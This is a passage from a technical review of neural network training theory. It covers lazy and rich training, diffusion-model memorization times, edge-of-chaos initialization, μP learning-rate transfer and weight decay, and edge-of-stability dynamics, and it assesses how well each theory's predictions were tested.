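With the standard factor 1/√m, where m is the width, changing every unit by Δ in a helpful direction changes the output by m × Δ/√m = √m Δ. Each unit therefore needs to change by only about 1/√m to change the output by about 1. That is 0.01 at a width of 10,000, and it goes to zero as the width grows. In this regime, which theorists call lazy training, the hidden units keep responding to inputs much as they did at the start, and the kernel stays fixed.

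With the factor 1/m, the same change Δ moves the output by only Δ, so each unit must change by an amount of order one, however wide the network is. The hidden units come to respond to different aspects of the input, which researchers call feature learning, and the kernel changes with them. This is rich training, and μP extends the idea to deep networks. Some theorists explain grokking as a late change from lazy to rich training.

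A finite network can show both kinds of behavior. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a student network with 200 ReLU units learns from a teacher with three. When they multiplied the student's output by 0.1, its weights grew substantially and gathered around the teacher's three directions. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. A large multiplier turns tiny changes in the weights into large changes in the output, so the linear approximation remains accurate throughout training. In this simplified network, changing the multiplier alone switched the regime in the direction the theory predicts.

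Kernels do change in more ordinary networks. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained a four-layer network and a small vision transformer on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. The alignment between the kernel's leading modes and the labels rose during training, and rose more at larger learning rates. According to the test-error formula, a better-aligned kernel needs fewer examples, so a network whose kernel changes this way can do better than expected from its initial kernel.

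### What a fixed kernel gets wrong

The kernel theory fails most clearly in predicting how many examples a network needs. Suppose the inputs have D dimensions and no preferred direction. A rotation-invariant kernel then gives the same eigenvalue to every polynomial mode of a given degree k. There are roughly Dᵏ/k! such modes, and they share a total learnability limited by the number of examples. With 1,000 input dimensions, the kernel needs on the order of 500,000 examples to learn a quadratic function, even if the function depends on only one direction in the input. A rich network can find that direction and concentrate its weights there. As Simon and colleagues recount, theorists have proved that nonlinear networks can learn some targets of this kind from fewer examples than kernel methods, so the kernel theory often overestimates how many examples a network needs.

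The parity problem, deciding whether a string of d bits contains an odd or even number of ones, is an extreme case of the kernel's limits. Simon, Dickens and colleagues used the conservation law to show that, when d is odd, any rotation-invariant kernel needs at least 2^(d−1)(1 − √ε) examples to bring the test error below ε. For 21 bits and an error of 0.25, that is 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible strings. This bound applies to lazy networks and does not by itself limit rich ones.

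The fixed kernel also gives the wrong learning times for networks in the rich regime. Karkada and colleagues trained ReLU networks of width 8,192 in this regime, each on a single polynomial, until the error fell below 0.1. On both Gaussian data and CIFAR-5m images, the networks learned the polynomials in the order given by the kernel's eigenvalues. But the training time grew as λ^(−1/2), where λ is the eigenvalue, whereas the kernel theory gives λ^(−1). A mode with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore took about 10 times as long to learn, when the theory predicts 100 times. When the researchers rescaled the output to make training lazy, the exponent returned to −1. Changing the width, depth, learning rate or batch size left the exponent of −1/2 essentially unchanged, but in still richer networks it was about −0.4. The kernel theory predicts the order of learning even outside the regime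 it was made for. The exponent of −1/2 is an empirical result that still needs a derivation.

Dynamical mean-field theory does not assume a fixed kernel. Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan published a version for deep networks in 2022. In an infinitely wide network, no single unit has a noticeable effect on the rest, so each unit behaves like an independent draw from the same random process. That process depends on two kernels in each layer. One measures how similar the layer's activity is for any two inputs at any two moments of training, and the other does the same for the gradients passed backward through the network. Because these kernels are also averages over the units, a theorist starts with a guess for the kernels, simulates many units, averages over them to get better kernels, and repeats until the kernels stop changing. The final kernels give the NTK and the network's outputs at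 every moment of training.

In Bordelon and Pehlevan's comparisons, this solution described wide networks accurately in cases where the fixed-kernel approximation failed. This is agreement of the second grade, on small problems. The method requires a lot of computation because it compares all pairs of times as well as all pairs of inputs. With 100 examples and 100 time steps, each kernel has 100 million entries. For convolutional networks trained on CIFAR images, Bordelon and Pehlevan instead compared networks of different widths and found that the loss and the kernels changed in much the same way when the strength of feature learning was the same. This supports using the infinite-width limit for finite networks, but it doesn't test a learning curve calculated in advance.

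### Two training times in diffusion models

The order of learning also determines what a network has learned if training stops early. Simon, Dickens and colleagues used this to explain why an image classifier's test error after a given number of steps hardly depends on the size of the training set until the network has nearly fitted that set. In their kernel model, test error is limited by training time until a time of about 1/κ, and by the number of examples afterward. The formula gave the right transition time for kernel regression on MNIST, and a deep network trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. For the deep network, the model explained an effect that was already known, and the match was qualitative.

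A similar calculation answers a practical question about diffusion models. These models learn to predict the random noise mixed into their training images. They then generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. To do this, they need a function called the score, which points from a noisy image toward more probable ones.

A diffusion model that reached the lowest possible training loss would learn the score of the training set, so removing noise would always produce one of the training images. Models such as Stable Diffusion reproduce some of their training images but mostly generate new ones, even though many have enough parameters to memorize. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, traced this to how long memorization takes.

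They analyzed a random-feature network, which has two layers of weights but trains only the second:

s(x) = (1/√p) A σ(Wx/√d)

The input x has d dimensions, W contains fixed random weights, σ is a nonlinear function such as tanh, and A contains the trained weights for p hidden units. The n training examples come from a Gaussian distribution. The output is linear in A, so the network trains like one with a fixed kernel. Each mode settles at a rate proportional to Δλ/(p/d), where Δ is the variance of the added noise and λ is an eigenvalue of U. The matrix U contains the correlations between hidden units, averaged over the noisy training examples.

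The remaining task is to find the eigenvalues of U. Bonnaire and colleagues used the replica method, and a rigorous calculation with random matrices gives the same answer. When p is much larger than n, and n much larger than d, the eigenvalues fall into separate groups:

- About d eigenvalues are large, of order p/d, and do not depend on n. They belong to the structure of the whole distribution, which any large sample would reveal.
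- About n eigenvalues are much smaller, close to v²p/n, where v² depends on the noise level and on σ. They belong to the peculiarities of the particular training set.
- The others have no effect on either the training loss or the test loss.

The training times follow by inverting the rates. For the large eigenvalues, the factors of p/d cancel, which leaves a time of order 1/Δ. This is τ_gen, the time needed to generate good samples, and it does not depend on n. For the smaller eigenvalues, the time is

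τ_mem ≈ (p/d) / (Δ v² p/n) = n / (d Δ v²)

The training time before memorization starts should therefore grow in proportion to the number of training examples. Between τ_gen and τ_mem, the model generates good new samples, and this window widens as the dataset grows. In a separate regime of the theory, where n is larger than p, the network has too few parameters to memorize the examples however long it trains.

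Simulations of the random-feature network, a test of the second grade, used 100 input dimensions, 6,400 hidden units and 400 to 3,200 examples. The training and test losses separated at times that scaled as predicted.

The more demanding test used U-Nets, a standard type of network for diffusion models, and CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. Bonnaire and colleagues converted the photographs to 32 × 32-pixel grayscale images and trained networks of 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 of them. At intervals they generated 10,000 images from each network and compared the images' statistics with those of real photographs. They counted a generated image as memorized if it was less than a third as far from the nearest training image as from the second nearest.

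Image quality peaked after about 100,000 steps for every dataset size. Memorization began much later, and when the researchers divided training time by the number of training images, n, the memorization curves for different datasets coincided, rising at about 300 steps per image. For 1,024 images, memorization should therefore begin at roughly 307,000 steps. The network trained on that dataset had memorized nothing after 190,000 steps, but after 1.62 million steps 47.2% of its generated images were copies. With 32,768 images, the test loss remained close to the training loss even after 11 million steps.

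Memorization might start later on larger datasets only because, with batches of fixed size, the network sees each image less often. To test this, Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks on 128 to 512 images, using the whole dataset at every step, so that after any given number of steps each network had seen each of its images equally often. The number of steps before memorization began still grew in proportion to the dataset size n, so repetition alone cannot explain the delay.

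The delay also appeared in a different type of network trained on artificial data from two overlapping Gaussian distributions. On those data it persisted when the researchers switched to Adam, the usual optimizer for diffusion models, although both times came after far fewer steps. Among U-Nets with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, both times were proportional to 1/width, so the dataset size at which they coincide stayed about the same. For the 4-million-parameter network, that size works out to about 330 images (100,000 steps divided by 300 steps per image). With fewer images, memorization starts before the network has learned to generate good ones.

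The face experiments meet the standard of the third grade for the two scaling laws because one time is constant and the other grows in proportion to n, with neither exponent fitted. The agreement is notable because the U-Net trains all its layers, while the random-feature network keeps its first layer fixed. The values of 100,000 and 300 came from the measured curves, not from the theory. The paper also presents the experiments before the calculation, so the agreement may be partly a retrodiction. The experiments covered only small images and fairly small networks. Based on the measured value of 300, if the same 4-million-parameter network can still memorize 65,536 faces, it should start to do so after about 20 million steps. Training it for that long would be a test of the fourth grade.

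## Choosing initial weights and learning rates for larger networks

Before training, engineers must choose how large the random initial weights should be and how big a step the optimizer should take. The best choices change as a network gets wider or deeper. Trying many values is practical for a small network but too expensive for the largest language models, so engineers need rules for adjusting them as networks grow. Theorists have derived several such rules by tracking the sizes of the numbers inside a network, first with untrained random weights and then during training.

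### How random layers change the similarity of two inputs

In a fully connected network with N units per layer, unit i of the next layer receives the sum Σⱼ Wᵢⱼφ(zⱼ) + bᵢ. Here zⱼ is the sum that arrived at unit j, φ is a nonlinear function such as tanh, and bᵢ is a constant called a bias. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied networks with random weights of variance σ_w²/N and random biases of variance σ_b². In a wide layer, each z adds up many independent terms and is therefore nearly Gaussian. Its variance q changes from layer l to the next according to

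qₗ₊₁ = σ_w² E[φ(√qₗ u)²] + σ_b²

where E is an average over a standard Gaussian variable u. With tanh, q often settles at a fixed value q* within four layers.

Two inputs to the same network produce two Gaussian variables at each unit, z and z′, with some correlation c. Once both variances have reached q*, the same reasoning gives

cₗ₊₁ = (σ_w² E[φ(z)φ(z′)] + σ_b²) / q*

Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 always leads to c = 1. If the inputs differ slightly, each unit multiplies the small difference z − z′ by the slope φ′. The random weights then mix these differences, and the gap 1 − c changes by a constant factor per layer:

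1 − cₗ₊₁ ≈ χ₁(1 − cₗ), where χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* u)²]

When χ₁ is below 1, all inputs become more alike with depth, which Poole and colleagues call the ordered phase. In the chaotic phase, where χ₁ is above 1, similar inputs move apart until their correlation falls to a fixed value. In both phases, deep enough layers keep almost no information about how similar the inputs originally were. Theorists call the boundary, χ₁ = 1, the edge of chaos. Simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer closely followed the calculated curves, which is a test of the second grade.

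### A limit on trainable depth

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned this into a prediction about training. In the ordered phase, the gap 1 − c shrinks as e^(−l/ξ), with a depth scale

ξ = −1/ln χ₁

ξ is about 9.5 layers when χ₁ = 0.9 and about 99.5 layers when χ₁ = 0.99. It is infinite at the edge of chaos. The formula for the chaotic phase is similar but replaces χ₁ with the slope of the correlation map at its new fixed point.

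The average squared gradient also changes by a factor of χ₁ per layer going backward through the network. Over 100 layers, χ₁ = 0.9 shrinks it to about 0.00003 of its original size, and χ₁ = 1.1 multiplies it by about 14,000. Schoenholz and colleagues measured gradients on handwritten digits in random networks with 240 layers of 300 units. The rates of growth and decay agreed well with the formula, except near the edge of chaos, where the networks' finite width mattered.

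They then proposed that a network can learn only if its depth is not much greater than ξ. To test this, they trained networks of 10 to 300 layers with a range of initial weight variances on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The border between networks that learned and those that failed followed the curve 6ξ for both datasets and for two optimizers. The theory gave the shape of this curve without fitting, which is a success of the third grade. They took the factor of 6 from the results and could not explain it.

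Dropout made a sharper test possible. It switches off random units during training, chosen separately for each input, so even two identical inputs become different inside the network. Under the theory, ξ is then finite for every choice of initial weights, although the size of the gradients can remain stable. If vanishing gradients alone limited depth, well-chosen weights should still allow very deep networks to train. In the experiments, switching off as little as 1% of the units limited trainable depth to about 100 layers, and the border again followed ξ.

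*Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (Xiao, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) extended the calculation to convolutional networks and found the same boundary between order and chaos. The curve 6ξ again matched the border between trainable and untrainable networks, for depths of up to 600 layers.

Starting at the edge of chaos keeps gradients stable on average, but they can still shrink in some directions and grow in others. Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this because they don't change a vector's length. A 4,000-layer network with orthogonal weights reached 95% accuracy on MNIST in 10,000 steps, while one with ordinary random weights was still below 60% after 90,000. On CIFAR-10, however, test accuracy fell as depth increased. According to the theory, this happened because the filters average neighboring positions and so gradually erase spatial detail. Xiao and colleagues therefore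 put all the initial weight at the center of each filter.

With this change, they trained a 10,000-layer network without the usual training aids, such as normalization layers or skip connections. It reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. A 2,048-layer network with orthogonal weights spread across each filter had reached only about 70% on CIFAR-10. This was a successful intervention, the fifth grade, although the theory didn't predict how much training and accuracy would improve, only that they would.

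The extra depth had little practical value, because accuracy stopped improving after tens or hundreds of layers. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes evidence that starting at the edge of chaos does not by itself lead to good generalization. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) objects that this literature never defines the "signal" that is supposed to propagate, or shows why it should depend on correlations between inputs. That is a fair criticism of the explanation, but the trainability experiments do not depend on a definition of "signal", because they compared a calculated length with the depth at which training failed.

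Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, corrects the boundary for networks of finite width by treating the logarithm of the distance between two inputs as a random walk from layer to layer. For example, if each layer multiplies the distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average distance over many networks stays constant, but the distance in a typical network shrinks by 1% every two layers, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. A typical network therefore needs slightly larger weights to keep the distance constant. For tanh networks with a bias variance of 0.05, the weight variance σ_w² must rise by about 7.9/N.

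At a width of 64, the formula gives an increase of 0.12, and simulations gave 0.14. At widths of 256 and above, the formula and simulations agreed within statistical error. The correction is small but matters in deep networks. At a width of 64, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 8% of its original size on the old boundary and 83% on the corrected one. The theory correctly predicted a much smaller shift for orthogonal weights, but the measured value was 13 to 18% below the prediction for reasons Caesar could not identify.

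### A learning-rate rule for wider layers

A network with good initial weights still needs suitable learning rates. Greg Yang and Edward Hu addressed this problem in 2021 with μP, whose central rule can be derived by estimating the sizes of a few sums.

Suppose a hidden unit has n inputs xⱼ, each of order 1, and its output is y = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ. Before training, the weights are random and unrelated to the inputs, so the terms partly cancel and their sum is about √n times a typical term. So y is of order 1 only if the weights are of order 1/√n.

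An update behaves differently. The slope of the loss with respect to wⱼ is the slope with respect to y multiplied by xⱼ, so a training step changes each weight in proportion to its own input. The terms Δwⱼxⱼ then all have the same sign and add up without canceling. Adam, the optimizer behind most language models, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so every weight moves by about η. The output therefore changes by about nη. To keep this change the same at every width, the learning rate must obey

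η ∝ 1/n

A learning rate of η = 0.001 that works at a width of 256 changes the output by about 0.256 in one step. At a width of 4,096, the same learning rate would change it by about 4.1, which could make training unstable. Dividing η by 16, as the rule requires, gives 0.0000625 and brings the change back to about 0.256.

The layer that turns words into lists of numbers keeps the same Adam learning rate at every width, because the number of its inputs does not grow with the network. The output layer needs a learning rate proportional to 1/n and initial weights of size 1/n instead of 1/√n. Lowering a single learning rate for the whole network therefore does not work well, because it would stabilize the hidden and output layers but the word representations would hardly learn. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the hidden layers' learning rate stays constant as width grows, because under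 μP their gradients already shrink as 1/n.

### From 40 million to 6.7 billion parameters

If every layer changes at the same pace at every width, the best learning rate might also stay the same, apart from the known scaling factor. An engineer could then find it on a small network and use it on a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested this with ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. Under the usual parameterization, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under μP, the best rate at a width of 128 was also best at 8,192. This confirmed the predicted exponent, which had not been fitted to the data.

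The researchers' largest test used the design of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They searched for good settings on a network of width 256 with about 40 million parameters, then used μP's scaling to transfer them to a network of width 4,096 with 6.7 billion parameters. The search took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model they retrained with the original GPT-3 settings. Across all evaluations, the μP model performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters.

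The paper reports flaws in the comparison. The retrained model mistakenly encoded word positions differently, and the μP model ran at higher numerical precision because training often diverged at the lower precision. The researchers chose the settings before the large run, as the fourth grade requires, but the theory predicted where the best learning rate would lie. They could not afford to search for that rate at full size, so the run shows that the transferred settings were good but doesn't establish whether they were the best.

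Evidence that companies use μP in production is mostly indirect. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A among the language models whose published recipes include a variant of μP. Meta used an internal method called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used μP, and the GPT-4 report cites a μP paper with co-authors from OpenAI. This fits Jamie Simon's account that large laboratories use μP heavily.

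### Adding layers

In transformers, the standard design for language models, each block adds its result to a running list of numbers h instead of replacing it. For a network with L such blocks, theorists write

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + L^(−α) Fₗ(hₗ)

where F is the calculation inside a block and α determines how much each block contributes. At the start of training, the blocks' results are roughly independent, so L of them add up to about √L times one of them. This total stays finite only if α is at least 0.5. A related argument about updates during training limits α to at most 1.

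Theorists disagreed about the best value of α within this range. In 2023, Yang and colleagues argued that settings could not truly transfer across depth for any α, and that 0.5 worked best in practice. In 2024, Blake Bordelon and colleagues found that α = 1 allowed better learning in very deep networks. Dey, Zhang and colleagues compared the two values in language models of 2 to 128 layers in *Don't be lazy* (2025). The best learning rate and initial weight size stayed the same as depth increased only when α = 1. Dey and colleagues call this choice, together with matching rules for other settings, CompleteP.

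Among models with about 1.9 billion total parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than μP to reach the same loss when each used its best shape. For a narrow network with 179 layers, it needed 34.4% less. The rule with α = 0.5 did worse than μP in both cases.

Dey and colleagues explain the result with a block that contains two weights, F = w₂w₁h. Each weight must change by about L^(α−1) for all the blocks together to change h by a fixed amount. The part of a block's change that is linear in these updates then has size L^(−α) × L^(α−1) = 1/L, and the part that contains the product of both updates has size L^(−α) × L^(2α−2) = L^(α−2). The ratio of the nonlinear part to the linear part is therefore L^(α−1). With α = 0.5 and 100 blocks, this ratio is a tenth of its value for a single block, so each block becomes lazier as the network deepens. With α = 1, the ratio does not depend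 on depth.

This argument also explains an apparently conflicting result. Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, found that learning rates did transfer across depth with α = 0.5 when each block had one layer of weights, but not when it had several. A block with one layer is linear in its weights, so it has no nonlinear part to lose. However, Dey and colleagues saw their experimental results before they added the requirement that singles out α = 1, so the requirement explains those results but did not predict them.

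### Weight decay and the broken assumption

μP's learning-rate rule assumes that an update lines up with the inputs while the weights themselves do not. Relative to its size, an update should therefore affect a layer's output √n times as much as the weights do. At a width of 4,096, that is 64 times. Kosson and colleagues measured this ratio while training Llama-style language models. It started near the expected value but soon fell to about 1 at every width they compared.

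Batch size helps explain this. Suppose an update combines gradients from B pieces of text. For each piece, its own gradient is fully aligned and contributes an amount proportional to n. The other gradients are randomly aligned, so each contributes only about √n, with a random sign. Together they contribute about √B × √n, which exceeds n when B is greater than n. In Kosson and colleagues' experiments, each batch contained 1,048,576 tokens (words or parts of words), while layers had at most 6,144 inputs. Early in training, the gradients from different pieces of text are similar, so the update still behaves as μP assumes. As they become less alike, the random contributions come to exceed the aligned one.

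During training, accumulated updates replace the weights' initial random values, so the weights come to line up with the inputs about as much as a new update does. Wide and narrow networks then need the same relative update (the size of an update divided by the size of the weights). But μP makes relative updates smaller in wider networks. In the example above, widening the layer from 256 to 4,096 divides the learning rate by 16 and the initial weights by 4, so the relative update falls by a factor of 4.

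Weight decay can undo this reduction. AdamW, a common version of Adam, multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ sets the strength of the decay. Let w be the typical size of a weight. If updates of size η point in random directions, one step changes w² to about w² − 2ηλw² + η². The shrinking and the growth balance when

w² = η/(2λ), so that η/w = √(2ηλ)

At this equilibrium, the relative update depends only on the product ηλ. Under "standard" decay, λ stays fixed when μP divides the learning rate by m, the factor by which the width has grown. Under "independent" decay, the engineer also multiplies λ by m, which leaves the product unchanged. The simplified equations give these values for the example:

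| Network | η | λ | Relative update at the start | Relative update at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 256 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Width 4,096, standard decay | 0.0000625 | 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.35% |
| Width 4,096, independent decay | 0.0000625 | 1.6 | 0.4% | 1.4% |

Standard weight decay preserves the scaling that μP prescribes, but independent weight decay eventually cancels it. Several groups had already found that learning rates transfer well only with independent decay. Kosson and colleagues confirmed this with models of up to 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. Independent decay also kept the relative change in a layer's output nearly the same across widths, which is the goal of μP. Without decay, learning rates transferred better than with standard decay but worse than with independent decay.

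If independent decay cancels μP's scaling, μP can help only near the start of training. If the wide network in the table used η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1 instead, its relative update would still be 1.4% at equilibrium, but it would start at 6.4% rather than 0.4%. In this setting, μP acts like a stronger learning-rate warmup, the common practice of starting with small steps and gradually enlarging them.

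Kosson and colleagues tested this by removing μP's scaling and changing the warmup. Raising the learning rate linearly over the first 10% or even 50% of training gave poor transfer. Also multiplying it by a factor that grew exponentially from 1/m to 1 restored most of the benefit, although this warmup could need tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. Image networks trained on ImageNet needed no extra warmup. These experiments all used AdamW, and Kosson and colleagues still consider μP with independent decay a practical choice.

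The findings do not contradict the mathematics of μP, which describes a network whose layers widen without limit while the batch size stays fixed. But language models are usually trained with far more tokens in a batch than units in a layer.

### Why a small network can predict the best learning rate

Even where μP's assumptions hold, they do not fully explain why it is useful. As networks get wider, their best learning rates should approach that of an infinitely wide network. Transferring a rate from a small network to a larger one is useful only if the best rate gets close to its limit at a smaller width than the loss does. If the small network's loss were also close to its limit, there would be no reason to train the larger one. Yang and colleagues called this difference a theoretical puzzle and left it open.

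Sharpness is one candidate for a quantity that settles early. Noci and colleagues trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10. Under μP, sharpness followed almost the same curve at every width, while the differences in loss between widths grew during training. Under the scaling that leads to a fixed kernel, sharpness fell as width increased, and the best learning rate did not transfer. Sharpness limits the step size on a quadratic loss, so consistent sharpness could plausibly explain why the learning rate transfers, but these experiments show only a correlation across parameterizations.

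Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, give a precise condition for when transfer saves computation. Let a be the difference between the best loss at width n and at infinite width, and b the difference between the best hyperparameters at those two widths. Near its lowest point, the loss is roughly a parabola in the hyperparameter, so using the small network's setting on the large one raises the loss above its minimum roughly in proportion to b². Transfer takes less computation than tuning the large network directly if b² shrinks faster than a as the width grows.

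They proved that this happens for a simple model with fixed random features, where a and b both shrink as 1/n and the extra loss from transfer shrinks as 1/n². But μP does not guarantee it. When they trained a two-layer ReLU network to decide whether a point lies inside a ball, the best learning rate drifted as the width increased, and b² shrank only about as fast as a. In another artificial task, the best learning rate jumped at a width of 8,192, so a search on smaller networks would have led to the wrong rate.

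Ghosh and colleagues suggest that learning-rate transfer works for language models because a few directions in each weight matrix account for most of the fall in loss. They trained a small Llama-style model at widths from 128 to 2,048 and split each step's improvement between the 60 most effective directions and the rest. The leading directions contributed nearly the same amount at every width. The remaining directions produced most of the gain from extra width but had little influence on the best learning rate. The rate chosen at width 128 was almost optimal at 2,048.

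This evidence is qualitative, but results with another optimizer support it. Muon, a newer optimizer that spreads each update more evenly over many directions, made the leading directions less dominant, and the learning rate transferred less well. Kosson and colleagues had expected such optimizers to control feature learning more reliably because their updates may keep a constant alignment with the inputs, but steadier alignment evidently does not guarantee better transfer.

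### What a working rule confirms

*Tensor Programs V* itself supports LawrenceC's objection in *Quick Paper Review* that a simple toy model gives the same scaling rules. A network with one input, n linear hidden units and one output computes f(x) = (Σⱼ vⱼuⱼ)x, where the uⱼ are of order 1. One gradient step adds a multiple of uⱼ to each vⱼ, so the output gains a term proportional to Σⱼ uⱼ², which grows as n. Dividing the output layer's learning rate by n prevents this growth. The derivation of the hidden-layer rule above was hardly more complicated.

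The transfer experiments support an estimate that the linear model and the full infinite-width theory share, so the objection is right that they give no reason to prefer the full theory. The full theory does extend the estimate to nonlinear networks beyond the first training step, and it supports an argument that μP is the only parameterization under which hyperparameters transfer across width. But Kosson and colleagues measured this later stage of training and found that, in large language models, the alignment assumption shared by the linear model and the full theory breaks down.

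The trainable-depth experiments tested their theory more directly than most μP experiments did. Schoenholz and colleagues calculated a length, measured the corresponding quantity inside random networks and then used dropout to distinguish their theory from a rival explanation. Most μP experiments checked only whether the final recipe worked, and a different mechanism, a slower start to training, was later found to produce much the same benefit. Engineers can rely on the recipe for the range of sizes, optimizers and batch sizes on which others have tested it. Beyond that range, they would need to know which mechanism is at work, because changing weight decay or warmup can alter the result even if width stays the same.

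## Learning rate and curvature at the edge of stability

The learning rate sets the speed of training and how steeply the loss can curve around the weights before gradient descent becomes unstable. In ordinary networks, training raises the curvature to that limit and then holds it there. Theorists now have equations for the path the weights take in this state.

### The limit, just below and just above

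On the parabola L(θ) = ½Sθ², where S is the sharpness, each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηS, so θ converges to the minimum only if S is below 2/η, which is 200 for η = 0.01. After 50 steps, the weight's distance from the minimum shrinks to 0.5% of its original value at S = 190 and grows 117-fold at S = 210.

With many weights, the loss near any point looks roughly like a bowl that curves by different amounts in different directions. Gradient descent acts on each of the bowl's main directions separately, so the weights diverge along any direction with curvature above 200, even if the others curve gently. Classical theory therefore assumes that the sharpness S stays below this limit, which guarantees that each step lowers the loss by at least η(1 − ηS/2) times the squared length of the gradient. At S = 150 the guaranteed decrease is a quarter of η times that square, and at S = 200 it is zero.

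### What networks do at the limit

During training, sharpness rises toward 2/η and then hovers around that value. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Jeremy Cohen and colleagues named the rise "progressive sharpening" and the hovering "the edge of stability". The loss keeps falling over the long run while sharpness hovers.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) followed one such run in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, training a small vision transformer on 1,000 photographs with η = 0.01. Sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900. The weights then began to bounce back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, and the loss rose. Sharpness then dropped quickly below 200 and the bouncing died down, whereas on a parabola it would have kept growing. The cycle then began again. At about step 3,600,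 the curvature along a second direction also reached 200, and the weights bounced along both directions.

In the 2021 experiments, the researchers also lowered η during training, which raised the limit of 2/η. Sharpness immediately started to climb and stopped only at the new limit. This rules out the idea that sharpness levels off because the network has nothing left to learn. The experiment comes close to the fifth grade of test, a successful intervention, although no theory yet explained why the weights hover at the limit instead of diverging.

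### How the bouncing lowers the curvature

Earlier evidence came in 2020, when Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues began training wide networks at a learning rate too large for their initial curvature. According to Jiang and colleagues, the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, which for squared error is nearly proportional to the sharpness, fell until training was stable again. Lewkowycz and colleagues called this the catapult mechanism. A catapult happens once, at the start of training, whereas at the edge of stability progressive sharpening keeps pushing the network back over the stability limit. When a single direction is unstable, the run therefore resembles a series of catapults.

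Damian, Nichani and Lee explained the recovery in *Self-Stabilization* (2022). The usual analysis approximates the loss by a parabola, which has the same curvature everywhere. They kept the next term, which describes how the curvature itself changes from place to place. Suppose the weights have moved a distance x from a point θ̄ along the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is

∇L(θ̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ̄) + xS(θ̄)u + ½x²∇S(θ̄)

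The first term moves the weights downhill as usual, and the second produces the bouncing. The third comes from the third derivatives of the loss and points in the direction that increases sharpness fastest. Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so this term lowers the sharpness. Because it contains x², it has the same sign on both sides of the valley and does not cancel out as the weights bounce. It is negligible when x is small and becomes strong as x grows.

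A loss with only two weights shows the whole cycle:

f(x, y) = ½yx² − cy

The loss has a valley along the line x = 0. Its floor slopes down toward larger y, and the curvature across it is y, so the valley gets narrower as the weights move downhill. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηy)x and adds η(c − ½x²) to y.

With η = 0.01 and c = 0.5, the curvature y rises by 0.005 per step while x is small, which is progressive sharpening. Once y passes 200, x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. When x² exceeds 1, y starts to fall, and when y drops below 200, x shrinks again. If x is 0.001 when y first reaches 200, y cycles between about 197.5 and 202.5 and x reaches about ±4. If x is smaller at that point, it takes longer to grow, so y rises further above 200.

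The curvature y returns to the same value after each cycle, so its rises and falls cancel. The average of ½x² over a cycle is therefore exactly c, whatever the cycle's shape.

The example is simpler than a network in two ways. Its cycles never die down, and if x starts at exactly zero it stays there while y rises without limit. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) uses a version with a cubic term, which damps the cycles, and a slight slope across the valley, which keeps x away from zero. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) rigorously analyzes another simple function and explains why gradient descent finishes with a sharpness just below 2/η.

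### Averaging out the oscillation

The detailed motion is much harder to follow in a real network. With k directions at the limit, the number of interacting quantities grows as k², and the motion is often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for the average path instead of tracking individual bounces.

They split the weights at each step into a slowly moving average θ̄ and a displacement xu, and then averaged the gradient formula over many bounces. The displacement averages to zero, so the second term disappears. The average of x² is not zero. Calling it σ² and treating time as continuous gives

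dθ̄/dt = −η[∇L(θ̄) + ½σ²∇S(θ̄)]

The average path is thus gradient flow with an added penalty on sharpness, and the strength of the penalty depends on the size of the oscillation. To find σ², Cohen and colleagues relied on an observation: sharpness stays near 2/η. By the chain rule, it changes along the path at the rate

dS/dt = −η[∇S · ∇L + ½σ²|∇S|²]

Only one value of σ² makes this zero:

σ² = −2(∇S · ∇L)/|∇S|²

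On the floor of the two-weight valley, ∇S · ∇L = −c and |∇S| = 1, so σ² = 2c = 1, which matches the exact average over a cycle.

The resulting equation, the central flow, reduces to ordinary gradient flow when sharpness is below the limit. At the limit, it removes the part of the downhill motion that would raise sharpness further and keeps the rest. When several directions are at the limit, a covariance matrix replaces σ². Cohen and colleagues determine this matrix from three conditions: no curvature may exceed 2/η, the weights oscillate only in directions that are at the limit, and no variance may be negative.

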